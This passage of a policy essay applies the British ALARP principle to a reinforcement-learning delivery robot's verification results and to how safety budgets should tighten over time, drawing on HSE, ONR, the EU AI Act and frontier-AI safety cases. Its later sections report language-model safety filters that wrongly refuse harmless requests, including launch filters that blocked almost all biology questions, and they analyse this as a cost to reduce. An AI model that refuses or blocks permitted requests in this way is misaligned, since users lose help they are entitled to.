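- It must collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The 60% comes from domain knowledge. The 20 steps come from a hazard study, which found that around 20 in total could put the goods at substantial risk. The paper does not explain the 10%. Collisions put people at risk because operators have to retrieve damaged vehicles. HSE's appraisal counts only risks to people, so the collision limit matters more for ALARP than the limit on unsafe zones, which mainly protects cargo.

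At each step the policy earns

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the destination, $\beta$ is a scaling number and $c_t$ is a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for a collision. The published formula gives the penalties as negative numbers and then subtracts them, which would pay the vehicle 10 for crashing. This is presumably a misprint, since a policy trained that way would have learned to aim for the obstacle, but an assessor should check the code.

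The team trained the policy for 500 missions of up to 500 steps each, a number it chose from experience. The training algorithm was DDPG, in which one neural network learns to rate actions and another learns to choose actions that the first rates highly. The policy's input is 48 distance readings, 16 each for the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. The policy receives no count of the steps it has spent in unsafe zones, and its network has no memory. It therefore can't act more cautiously on its nineteenth step in a zone than on its first, which makes a strict cap of 20 steps hard to guarantee.

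### The results

The developers tested the finished policy on 1,000 random missions. A separate verification team ran another 500, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, which it analysed with a program called PRISM.

| | Internal tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
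|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000, to build the model |
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Did neither (by subtraction) | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle. They advise reconsidering the training and test plans.

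The paper does not discuss the missions in the last row, about a third of the total, in which the vehicle ran out of energy. Successful missions in the internal tests ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. The stranded vehicles had nearly three times as many steps, so many of them were probably stuck or going in circles. Someone has to retrieve these vehicles too. Retrieving an undamaged vehicle may be safer than retrieving a damaged one, but there are about six times as many undamaged vehicles to retrieve, so the assessor should ask how much safer it is.

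### Does the evidence support the pass?

If a policy succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ missions, the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if the team repeated the test, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for 304 successes in 500 missions (60.8%) is about 2.2 percentage points, so a result 0.8 points above the 60% limit does not establish that the policy meets it. A policy with a true success rate of 58% would do at least this well about one time in nine. The team would have needed about 319 successes to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 60%.

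The failure near the obstacle is no better established. The standard error for 57.6% of 250 missions is 3.1 points, and a policy with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or lower about one time in four. The two tests support only the conclusion that the success rate is close to 60%. If the true rate is 60.8%, the team would need roughly 10,000 missions for an even chance of showing that it exceeds 60%.

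The general collision result is much stronger. The policy collided in 5.4% of 500 missions, with a standard error of 1 point, which is well below 10%. Near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 missions leave more doubt, because a policy that collided 10% of the time would have 19 or fewer about one time in eight. The assessor should ask for the raw counts, because the internal figure of 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number.

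The second requirement caps the time in unsafe zones at 20 steps for every mission, but the team reported only averages. Over the 500 general missions, the robot spent a total of 7,755 steps in unsafe zones. Every mission could have stayed within the cap, or 369 could have exceeded it with 21 steps each. Near the obstacle, the average was 23.48 steps, so some missions must have exceeded the cap. The team could have checked this directly by counting the missions with more than 20 steps. If there were none among the 500, it could have claimed with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of missions would exceed the cap.

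### What the model checking adds

The model-checking formulas contain another error. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the destination, but the formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3, which means the vehicle must usually crash and rarely arrive. The reported results match the intended meaning, so the labels were probably swapped only in the paper, but the assessor needs the PRISM files to confirm this.

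A further problem is that the published time in unsafe zones, 17.52, must come from a different formula than the one given. The given formula adds up the time until the vehicle reaches state 2, and PRISM normally treats such a total as infinite if the vehicle may never reach that state. On the reported figures, about 94% of missions never reach state 2. Even if the team meant state 3, about 40% never reach it.

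Even with the correct formulas, the model checking adds less than it seems to. Suppose the team set the model's probabilities to the frequencies it observed, so that if 30 of 100 vehicles in one state moved to another, the model gives that move a probability of 0.3. The model would then reproduce the averages of the missions it came from, and its success rate of 60.4% would be the share of the 5,000 missions that succeeded, which the team could have found by counting.

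Those missions are still useful as part of a larger sample. Together with the internal and general tests, they make 6,500 random missions with a success rate of 60.4% and a standard error of 0.6 points, which still does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The model itself would be more useful for questions that a simple count can't answer, such as how the risk of a collision grows as the vehicle approaches the obstacle with little energy left.

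### Whether fewer collisions were practicable

Even if better tests confirmed that the collision rate was below 10% everywhere, the developer would still have to explain under British law why it was not lower. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the nuclear regulator's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, similarly states that a facility may meet the regulator's numerical limits and still not have reduced its risks to ALARP.

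Imrie and colleagues report results for one trained policy and do not compare it with alternatives, so readers cannot tell whether 5.8% was the lowest practicable rate. There is some reason to think that reducing it further would have taken little extra computing. The two teams ran 6,750 simulated missions to test the policy and only 500 to train it. Training takes more computing per step than testing, but a developer who could run that many test missions would struggle to argue that another 500 training missions required too much computing.

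ONR wants an appraisal to begin with the safest option. For this vehicle, that is probably a *smaller operating area* without the obstacle. If the site manager can move the obstacle or fence off a clear lane, the vehicle cannot hit it, whatever the policy has learned. The developer would need to know how many deliveries this rules out and who would make them instead. If people carried the goods by hand, their injuries would reduce the benefit.

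A narrower restriction, such as forbidding starts within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, addresses the failed test but may prevent very few collisions. If the vehicle works in an area of 10 square metres (an assumed figure), only about 1.6% of random starts fall between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. At the reported rates, those missions account for about 2% of all collisions.

A *safety filter* looks promising because there is only one obstacle and nothing in the paper suggests that it moves. A filter that only stops the vehicle could leave it stranded, so the developer should also test one that steers away. The appraisal should include the collision rate with the filter on, the number of needless interventions and the number of stranded vehicles.

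The developer could also use the filter in training. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, a 2021 study, trained simulated cars using the same DDPG algorithm, with rule-based "safety cages" that could intervene. The cars drove more safely even when tested without the cages. The highway result doesn't give a figure for a delivery vehicle, but it is a good reason to run the experiment.

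*More starts near the obstacle* would give the policy practice where it did worst. With the same assumed area, 500 random training missions would include only about eight such starts. Developers have tools for this. In a bachelor's thesis, Scherer adapted a method that returns a simulated robot to selected situations during training, and tested it in Safety Gymnasium, the simulator Imrie and colleagues used.

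The developer should also measure the retrained policy's performance on ordinary missions, since extra practice near the obstacle could make it worse elsewhere. The verification team would also need a new test, because developers who know which test the vehicle failed can train for it.

*Longer training* is the simplest option. According to the paper, the number of successful missions was still rising at the end of training, but its plot shows a running total, which can never fall. The developer needs the success and collision rates for recent missions only. It could then train for 1,000 and 2,000 missions, from several random starting points, and see whether collisions keep falling.

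A *heavier penalty* takes only a change to one number, followed by retraining. The progress rewards over a mission add up to $\beta$ times the distance covered, so a vehicle that starts at distance $D_0$ and arrives earns $\beta D_0$. One that stands still outside the unsafe zones earns nothing. If the collision penalty is $K$ and the vehicle has a chance $q$ of colliding before it makes any progress, setting off is worthwhile when

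$$(1-q)\,\beta D_0 > qK, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{\beta D_0}{\beta D_0 + K}.$$

The paper does not give $\beta$. Assuming that $\beta$ is 1 and the destination is 2 metres away, a penalty of 10 makes a collision chance of up to 17% worth accepting, well above the 10% limit. Lowering that threshold to 10% would take a penalty of 18, and lowering it to 1% would take 198. But a heavier penalty also favours standing still more, and a third of the vehicles already fail to arrive. The developer should therefore report both collisions and stranded vehicles for each penalty it tries.

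| Option | Evidence for adopting it | Evidence that could justify refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller operating area | Share of collisions it prevents | Lost deliveries grossly outweigh the harm avoided, or the replacement is as dangerous |
| Safety filter | Fewer collisions with the filter running at its real speed | Stranded vehicles cause as much harm as the collisions prevented |
| More starts near the obstacle | Fewer collisions in a new test that the developers have not seen | No improvement, or more collisions on ordinary missions |
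| Longer training | Collision rate falls across several training runs | Rate stays level after repeated doublings |
| Heavier penalty | Fewer collisions at each penalty tried | Extra stranded vehicles offset the benefit |

A developer can also refuse any of these if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the net benefit, but needs figures for both. The benefit estimate has to account for the chance that retrieving a damaged vehicle injures someone, and the paper does not give that probability.

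The tests must also be large enough. The developer needs about 780 missions with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that an option halves a collision rate of 5.8%, and about 24,000 with each to have the same chance of detecting a reduction of one-tenth. The lack of a significant difference in a small test is therefore a poor reason to refuse an option that might have prevented one collision in ten.

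Uncertainty should not automatically favour the developer either. In a since-withdrawn note on hazardous installations, HSE expected duty-holders to adopt measures that seemed reasonable on their face when uncertainty was large. ONR also points out that a simple option can bring benefits sooner than a fuller one. The developer could fit a filter first and then work on the training.

### A model decision record

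ONR expects duty-holders to document every option they considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to justify their choice and the criteria behind it. The table applies these expectations to the delivery robot. It uses only the published results and has gaps where the developer still needs a figure.

| Entry | Content for this vehicle |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to release this version of the policy, and for which sites and goods |
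| People at risk | Operators who retrieve vehicles, and anyone else on the site. Chance of injury per retrieval: to be estimated, separately for damaged and stranded vehicles |
| Starting point | The policy as tested: 5.8% of missions end in a collision and 33.8% in a stranded vehicle, according to the model checking |
| Success requirement | Not established, either in general use or near the obstacle |
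| Unsafe-zone requirement | Broken near the obstacle. Number of missions over the cap elsewhere: to be counted |
| Collision requirement | Met in general use; not established near the obstacle |
| Options, safest first | Area without the obstacle; filter; more starts near the obstacle; longer training; heavier penalty; promising combinations, such as a filter with longer training |
| Result of each option | Collisions, stranded vehicles and missions over the cap, with the number of test missions and training runs: to be measured |
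| Sacrifice for each option | Staff time, computing, equipment and lost deliveries, less any savings: to be estimated |
| New risks from each option | For example, people carrying goods by hand, or needless stops: to be estimated |
| Comparison | Disproportion factor used, the reason for it, and whether another plausible factor would change the decision |
| Outcome | Not ready for release. Test the filter first, then complete the missing entries |
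| Responsibility | Name of the person who decided, the date, and any disagreement within the team |
| Reopening the decision | For example, more collisions in service than the tests predicted, or a change of site |

A developer who refuses an option should give a reason specific enough for somebody else to check, not just call the option "not cost-effective". For example, the developer might write: "We tested a filter that steers the vehicle away. It would cost $S$ and avoid harm worth $B$, after subtracting the harm from extra stranded vehicles. $S$ is more than $F$ times $B$, and remains so if the collision estimate is three times too low." With real figures in place of the letters, a reviewer can challenge any part of that.

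The record can be short if the choice is easy. If moving the obstacle takes ten minutes and inconveniences nobody, the developer should move it and record the move.

### Signs of a weak claim

*Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, which the Health and Safety Laboratory prepared for HSE, uses 26 case studies to contrast good assessments with common mistakes in industry. Some of these mistakes are especially easy to make with a trained policy.

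The clearest sign of a weak claim is that the developer gives "requirement met" as the reason to stop reducing risk. By that reasoning, this vehicle's developer would not need to consider a filter at a collision rate of 5.8%, because the limit is 10%, and could even let the rate rise to 9.9%.

A record with only one option is nearly as weak. The developer may have compared the finished policy with no policy at all, or with an alternative so expensive that nobody would choose it. A reviewer can ask for the cheapest measure the team rejected, and if the team cannot name one, it probably did not look for one.

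Repeated tests can also hide a failure. Suppose the vehicle's true success rate near the obstacle is the 57.6% the team measured. A new test of 250 missions would still show a success rate of 60% or more about a quarter of the time. A developer who ran four more tests without changing the policy would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. The record should list every test of each version, including the failures, and the reviewer should be suspicious if a requirement was loosened soon after the policy failed it.

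Other weak claims give the wrong kind of reason. A developer may say that it cannot afford a measure, but ONR disregards ability to pay and holds every duty-holder to the same standard. Or it may submit only a cost-benefit analysis, which neither ONR nor HSE accepts as sufficient. The analysis may also have come after the decision. If the developer ordered the vehicles in March and first costed the filter in June, the reviewer should ask what the analysis could still have changed.

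## Whether the budget should tighten as methods improve

A developer may rightly refuse more training this year because it costs too much, but that reason may not hold next year. The price of computing may fall, another firm may publish a better method, or the fleet may grow until the same improvement protects twice as many people. The developer then has to decide whether to lower the cost budget $d$, and whether it could ever raise the budget again.

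### What HSE expects when practice changes

HSE says good practice may change because new technology controls the risk better, controls become cheaper, managers find better ways of working, people learn more about the hazard, or they stop accepting a level of control that once seemed good enough.

A new plant must meet current good practice from the start. The owner of an existing plant must compare it with current good practice and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable, even if they don't bring the plant fully up to that standard. When a standards body raises a standard, HSE wants the owner to examine the plant again.

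In its note on hazardous installations, HSE also describes a continuing duty to review risks and possible measures as technology advances. It expects duty-holders to adopt new technology unless they can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". HSE says that relaxing a control will be exceptional, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when the number of people at risk falls significantly.

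The owner of a chemical plant can often wait for a revised standard before reassessing the plant. There are hardly any such standards for trained policies, so a policy's developer has to decide in advance what will prompt a review.

### A software update instead of a retrofit

The leniency towards existing plant makes sense for steel and pipework. An operator who fits a new valve may have to stop production, cut into a pipe and repeat the job at every site. A robot developer trains a new policy once and copies it to the whole fleet overnight, so the cost of the upgrade hardly depends on how many robots there are. But old robots have fewer years left to benefit, the developer has to check the new policy on them, and their computers may be too slow to run it.

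In the invented training example, a developer using a disproportion factor of $F = 3$ stopped after six doublings of training, because the seventh would have cost £128,000 and avoided only £26,200 of harm. Suppose the cost of training then falls by three quarters, and a separate round of checks costs £30,000.

| Situation | Sacrifice | Harm avoided | Sacrifice ÷ harm avoided | Decision at $F = 3$ |
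|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fleet, old price | £128,000 | £26,200 | 4.9 | May refuse |
| New fleet, new price | £32,000 | £26,200 | 1.2 | Must adopt |
| Three of five years left, no extra checks | £32,000 | £15,700 | 2.0 | Must adopt |
| Three years left, with separate checks | £62,000 | £15,700 | 3.9 | May refuse |
| Three years left, policy already trained for a newer fleet | £30,000 | £15,700 | 1.9 | Must adopt |
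| Part of a release due in six months | £32,000 | £13,100 | 2.4 | Must adopt |

A new fleet needs a round of checks anyway, so the developer cannot count their £30,000 cost against the extra training. For a fleet with three years left, that cost is enough to let the developer refuse a special release now, but the developer must include the seventh doubling in any release already due within about eleven months. If the developer has already trained the better policy for newer robots, it would pay only for the checks, and it must give the older robots the policy too.

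Cutting the cost to a quarter has the same effect as raising $F$ from 3 to 12, so a change in prices can matter more than the legal dispute over the word "grossly". The lower cost still does not require endless training. At the new price, the eighth doubling would cost a new fleet £64,000 and avoid £21,000 of harm. The ratio is 3.05, slightly above an $F$ of 3, so the developer could refuse the doubling.

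If the fleet started with 200 collisions a year, about 52 would remain after six doublings and about 42 after seven. The budget would fall from 0.26 to 0.21 collisions per 1,000 deliveries. If the price of training later rose again, the developer would have no reason to return to 0.26, because it has already paid for the better policy and keeping it costs nothing. Filters and margins are different because they can slow the robots down every day.

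### How quickly a safety measure can become cheaper

Language model developers use filters to detect and block dangerous conversations, such as requests for help with biological weapons. These filters need extra computing and wrongly block some harmless requests, but developers have published unusually good data on how these drawbacks have shrunk.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its first filter of this kind in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

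A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a replacement that begins with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads internal activity the language model already computes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% and wrongful refusals at 0.05%. The new system also protected better than the old one in testing.

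The team built and measured two other designs on the way. The table uses the figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| System | Extra computing (2025 filter = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 filter | 100 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

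Compute use fell sharply, but refusals fell less. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the 2026 comparison, the older filter refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The system that used the least compute also refused slightly more requests than the two designs before it.

Other work supports this. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that outperformed language-model filters at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation just after replying, which takes little computing because the model has already processed the text. The monitor flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive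 rate of 1%. The false-positive rate applies to flags, not refusals, so it is not comparable with the 0.05%. The assessments also improve when the model does, so a developer may get a better monitor without separate research.

Such a fall can reverse an ALARP decision. Suppose a firm spends £1 million a year on computing and a filter would prevent £50,000 of harm a year (both figures are invented). Leaving aside wrongful refusals, the filter would have cost £237,000 a year in 2025, or 4.7 times the benefit. In 2026 it would cost about £10,000, a fifth of the benefit. At $F = 3$, the firm could have refused the filter in 2025 but would have to adopt it in 2026, although neither the law nor the hazard had changed.

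A robot's filter may not become cheaper as quickly as a language model's. Probes work well on a large language model because it already computes a lot about the conversation, and the small network that steers a robot may compute much less that a probe could use. Sensors and brakes also have to be bought and fitted for each robot.

### The case for a tightening rule

Developers can unintentionally lose the safety benefit of better methods by keeping the budget fixed. Training tends to use up the budget, so a new method that lets the robot judge distances better may only make it faster, with the collision rate still at $d$. Lowering $d$ gives pedestrians a share of the benefit that would otherwise all go to customers.

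A rule written in advance also makes it harder to treat an old refusal as permanent. The continuing duty already requires a review, but a busy firm can easily put it off when no event makes it due. If the developer commits in the decision record to reconsidering the seventh doubling when its price falls below £47,000, anyone who checks the price can see whether the review is due.

### Objections to tightening

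Some engineers would rather leave a working policy alone, because retraining can introduce new faults. This is a serious objection, and the appraisal can account for it by subtracting the expected harm of new faults from the benefit. Suppose the developer retrains the older fleet's policy for £32,000 without extra checks, and a new fault would cause £100,000 of harm before anyone found it. If the chance of such a fault is slightly more than one in twenty, the net benefit falls from £15,700 to below £10,700, and the developer may refuse. Checks would reduce that chance, but at £30,000 they would make the measure too expensive.

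Waiting for a planned release avoids most of the problem. The developer will change and check the policy anyway, so only the fault risk added by the extra training counts against that training. The developer can also run the new version in the background first, as Anthropic did when it tested its 2026 filter on a month of real traffic. This method is less informative for a robot, because engineers can see which action the new policy would have chosen but not what would have happened next. A developer should therefore follow this with a trial on a few robots and keep the old version ready to restore.

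Tightening can also burden users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that an improved cybersecurity filter for the company's Fable 5 model flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. An appraisal should count such effects, like a robot's needless stops, as lost performance or, if they hurt someone, as harm.

Another objection is that nobody can plan for a budget that keeps changing. ALARP limits this problem by counting the trouble of changing as part of the sacrifice, so a firm does not have to rebuild its product for a trivial gain. The objection is much stronger against a rule that lowers the budget whenever results look good. Suppose the developer resets the budget each year to the lowest number of collisions so far. A fleet with a true average of 52 collisions a year will vary by about seven either way by chance. After five years the lowest count will typically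 be about 44, so the budget will have tightened by about 16% although the policy is no better. The same policy would then exceed the budget in most years. The developer should therefore lower the budget when a better method is available, rather than when the collision count happens to be low.

The language-model filters show another reason to wait before adopting improvements. The second design in the table needed 50% more computing than the first, and the third then cut the requirement by about four-fifths. A firm that had to adopt every improvement as soon as it appeared would have paid for the second design and a round of checks just before a cheaper design replaced it.

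### Why firms might hide what they can achieve

If a regulator bases next year's target on this year's performance, a firm that does well will face a harder target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In planned economies, for instance, a factory manager who beat the quota could expect a higher one the next year, and so had a reason to produce less than the factory could.

The same could happen with collisions. A firm that cares only about money will use a better method if it gains more from it, perhaps through fewer repairs, than a tighter budget would later cost it. If it would gain £12,000 but expects a tighter budget to cost it £20,000 (both figures are invented), it will leave the method unused, and the people the method would have protected will still get hurt.

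A fixed limit encourages a different kind of concealment. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits on estimated risk may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A firm under a tightening rule instead wants further improvement to look impossible or expensive. A reviewer should therefore check the risk estimates in both cases, and under a tightening rule should also check the prices and the list of options.

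Outsiders often cannot see those prices, even when a firm acts in good faith. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of cheaper filters at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld their methods' true costs "for commercial reasons". They gave illustrative figures instead, such as 0.1% of the model's computing for a simple probe.

The best answer is to base the target on what any competent developer could buy or copy, not on the firm's own record. If published methods and market prices make a seventh doubling reasonably practicable, a firm gains nothing by withholding its own results. A regulator can also compare similar firms, so one firm's good performance affects its competitors' targets more than its own. This comparison works badly with only two or three firms, since they can all hold back.

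The burden of proof also deters firms from hiding test results, because internal results that contradicted a firm's figures would ruin its defence. It does less to deter a firm from never running the tests. A regulator might reward firms for looking for improvements by promising not to tighten the budget for, say, two years after a firm discloses one. Under present law, such a promise could not excuse the firm from adopting a measure that was already reasonably practicable.

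### Rules tied to feasibility or the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty in different words. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text of the Act's risk-management article as of July 2026, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to review and update their risk management throughout each system's life. They must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

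Read literally, a technical feasibility test sets no limit on how far a developer must reduce a trained policy's risk. In the invented example, a twentieth doubling of training would be feasible, even though it would cost £262 million at the reduced price and avoid about £1,400 of harm. The article's softer language probably prevents this result. It covers only risks that the developer may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing technical information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements. It does not mention cost or include anything like a disproportion factor.

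The first draft was stricter, requiring developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking account of the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can always add one more measure. Their main evidence was the trouble the same phrase had already caused with medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. After ISO ruled out economic considerations, the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

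This is good evidence that a ban on considering cost can hide the calculation from reviewers, who then cannot correct it. It is weaker evidence that devices became less safe, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not try to measure. They recommended a test of reasonableness that openly weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and the loss of useful activity. Legislators partly followed this recommendation by replacing "as far as possible" with "technically feasible" and limiting the article to risks that a developer can reasonably mitigate, but they did not adopt the European Parliament's wording that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable.

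Fraser and Bello y Villarino also found the phrase "state of the art" close to circular, because a standard is supposed to reflect the state of the art, but people may look to the standard to find out what that is. In medical devices, the phrase seemed to mean something like current good practice in the industry. Article 9 as adopted does not use the phrase.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI still uses the phrase. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. This exception is narrower than gross disproportion, because expense is not grounds for it. The code does require effort proportionate to the risk, and it gives credit for an alternative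 that is equally safe and more efficient, much as HSE accepts an alternative that is at least as safe as good practice.

The tests respond differently to the same event:

| Event | ALARP | Technical feasibility, read literally | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better but very expensive method appears | Adopt unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate | Adopt | Adopt once the method is well established |
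| A known method becomes much cheaper | May become compulsory | Already compulsory | No change until the method is well established |
| No firm in the industry improves | Keep looking for practicable measures | Keep reducing risk | No change |

A rule tied to the state of the art is easier to check, because an inspector can look at what other firms do. But it exposes the public to the ratchet effect across a whole industry, since the standard doesn't rise if no firm improves. ALARP avoids that problem and responds directly to falling prices, but it depends on estimates that come mostly from the developer. ALARP is more useful for a pavement robot, because the industry has little established practice.

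### ALARP in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of this work for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. A rule that tightens the budget as methods improve fits much better in a safety case that is revised in this way than in a one-off argument for release.

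Feakins and colleagues use ALARP to address a problem with extreme harms. Analysts usually measure a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Human extinction appears infinitely severe, so a model with even a tiny chance of causing it appears infinitely risky. Feakins and colleagues answer that the "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible for accepting the risk, may still release the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

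This does not solve the problem they describe. If the harm has infinite value, any measure that makes it slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP therefore requires a finite value for the harm. At ORR's value of about £2.5 million for preventing a death, preventing 8 billion deaths would be worth about £20,000 trillion. Reducing the probability of those deaths by one in a billion would then be worth £20 million, and at $F = 10$ a company would have to spend up to £200 million on it. But nobody can measure a change of one in a billion in the probability of extinction.

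ALARP is more useful here as a way to organise the decision than as a calculation. It requires the company to list further measures, record what it did about each, and name who accepted the remaining risk, all of which Feakins and colleagues recommend. HSE's precautionary approach also fits, because it applies where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure. Under HSE's framework, a large enough risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, so a company could not use ALARP to justify every release.

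Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of industry standards one of the biggest obstacles, because engineers in other fields derive detailed safety requirements from them. Koessler and colleagues list ALARP as one possible criterion for accepting risk, alongside numerical limits and the use of the best available technology. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a numerical limit alone to decide a release. Unreliable estimates are also a problem for a budget meant to tighten by a calculated amount. A developer of delivery robots is much better placed to use such a budget, because it can count collisions.

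### A workable rule

Let $d^*$ be the budget that a fresh appraisal supports at today's prices. The basic rule is

$$d_{\text{new}} = \min(d_{\text{old}},\, d^*).$$

The developer lowers the budget if the new appraisal supports a lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To use the rule, the developer must decide when to reappraise, how large a change is worth making, and what to check before the new budget takes effect.

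Prices make the most useful *trigger*, because the developer can work them out when it refuses a measure. At $F = 3$, the seventh doubling becomes compulsory when its price falls to these limits:

| Years of service left | Price limit in a planned release | Price limit in a special release with £30,000 of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £78,600 | £48,600 |
| 4 | £62,900 | £32,900 |
| 3 | £47,200 | £17,200 |
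| 2 | £31,500 | £1,500 |
| 1 | £15,700 | None |

The developer can copy these figures into the decision record and compare them with current prices. Fleet growth should also trigger an appraisal, because doubling the number of deliveries roughly doubles the benefit for the same training cost. Other triggers should include a revised standard, a competitor's use of a measure that the developer rejected, and more collisions than the safety case predicted.

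Regular reviews catch anything else. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code suggested reviewing it on a schedule, such as every two years, so that companies could plan, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Two years is probably too long for a robot developer. The language-model filter became more than twenty times cheaper in one year, and a robot in service for five years would be reviewed only twice. An appraisal before each major release, and at least once a year, would take little work if the record is up to date.

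A *minimum step* prevents constant small changes. The developer would need about 1.35 million missions with each policy to have an 80% chance of confirming that the seventh doubling reduces collisions by 20%, from 0.26 to 0.21 per 1,000 deliveries. That is nearly seven years of the fleet's deliveries, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. Confirming a 10% reduction would take more than four times as many missions. The developer might therefore set the minimum at 20% and hold smaller improvements until together they reach it.

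The law sets no minimum step, so the developer cannot use this figure to refuse a measure that takes little effort. If an engineer can prevent a few collisions by correcting one number in a file, the developer should do so in the next release, even if the budget stays the same. The figure applies to changes in the formal limit and to the large tests that support them.

*Re-verification* comes before the new budget takes effect. The developer repeats the tests that the retraining may have invalidated, checks each group of people separately, and tries the new policy on a small part of the fleet. If the trial reveals a serious fault, the developer restores the old policy, which may not meet the new budget. The record should permit this exception and set a deadline for fixing the fault, because otherwise the fallback could become permanent unnoticed.

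### When the developer may relax a control

The rule should apply to the harm, not to every setting that helps to limit it. A better sensor might let a robot pass people at 50 centimetres as safely as it used to at 60. Narrowing the margin would then speed up deliveries without raising $d$. If the rule forbade this, developers would hesitate to start with a wide margin because they could never narrow it later.

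In 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology, even though it knew that most of them were harmless. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it improved the filter. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, retrained it and tested it again. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which was more capable at cybersecurity, but its filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

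Anthropic sensibly made improvements and ran checks before relaxing its safeguards. But it publicly gave a figure only for the reduction in diverted requests, and for dangerous requests said just that the new filter would still "generally" catch them. A developer who narrows a robot's margin should publish, or at least record, both the deliveries gained and the collision rate before and after, with its uncertainty.

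Raising $d$ itself needs a stronger reason. HSE's examples suggest two: evidence that the harm is much smaller than the developer believed, and a large fall in the number of people exposed. For example, if a firm moves its robots from a shopping street to a fenced industrial site, a filter that costs £50,000 a year and used to prevent £20,000 of harm may now prevent only £2,000. The ratio of cost to harm prevented rises from 2.5 to 25, and the firm could apply to switch the filter off at that site, though it should keep the filter on anywhere that still has shoppers.

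A rise in the developer's costs is a much weaker reason, and HSE does not give it as an example. A year with few collisions is not a reason, since it could be due to chance. Whoever approves the change should be independent of the team that wants faster deliveries, and should set a collision rate at which the old limit returns automatically.
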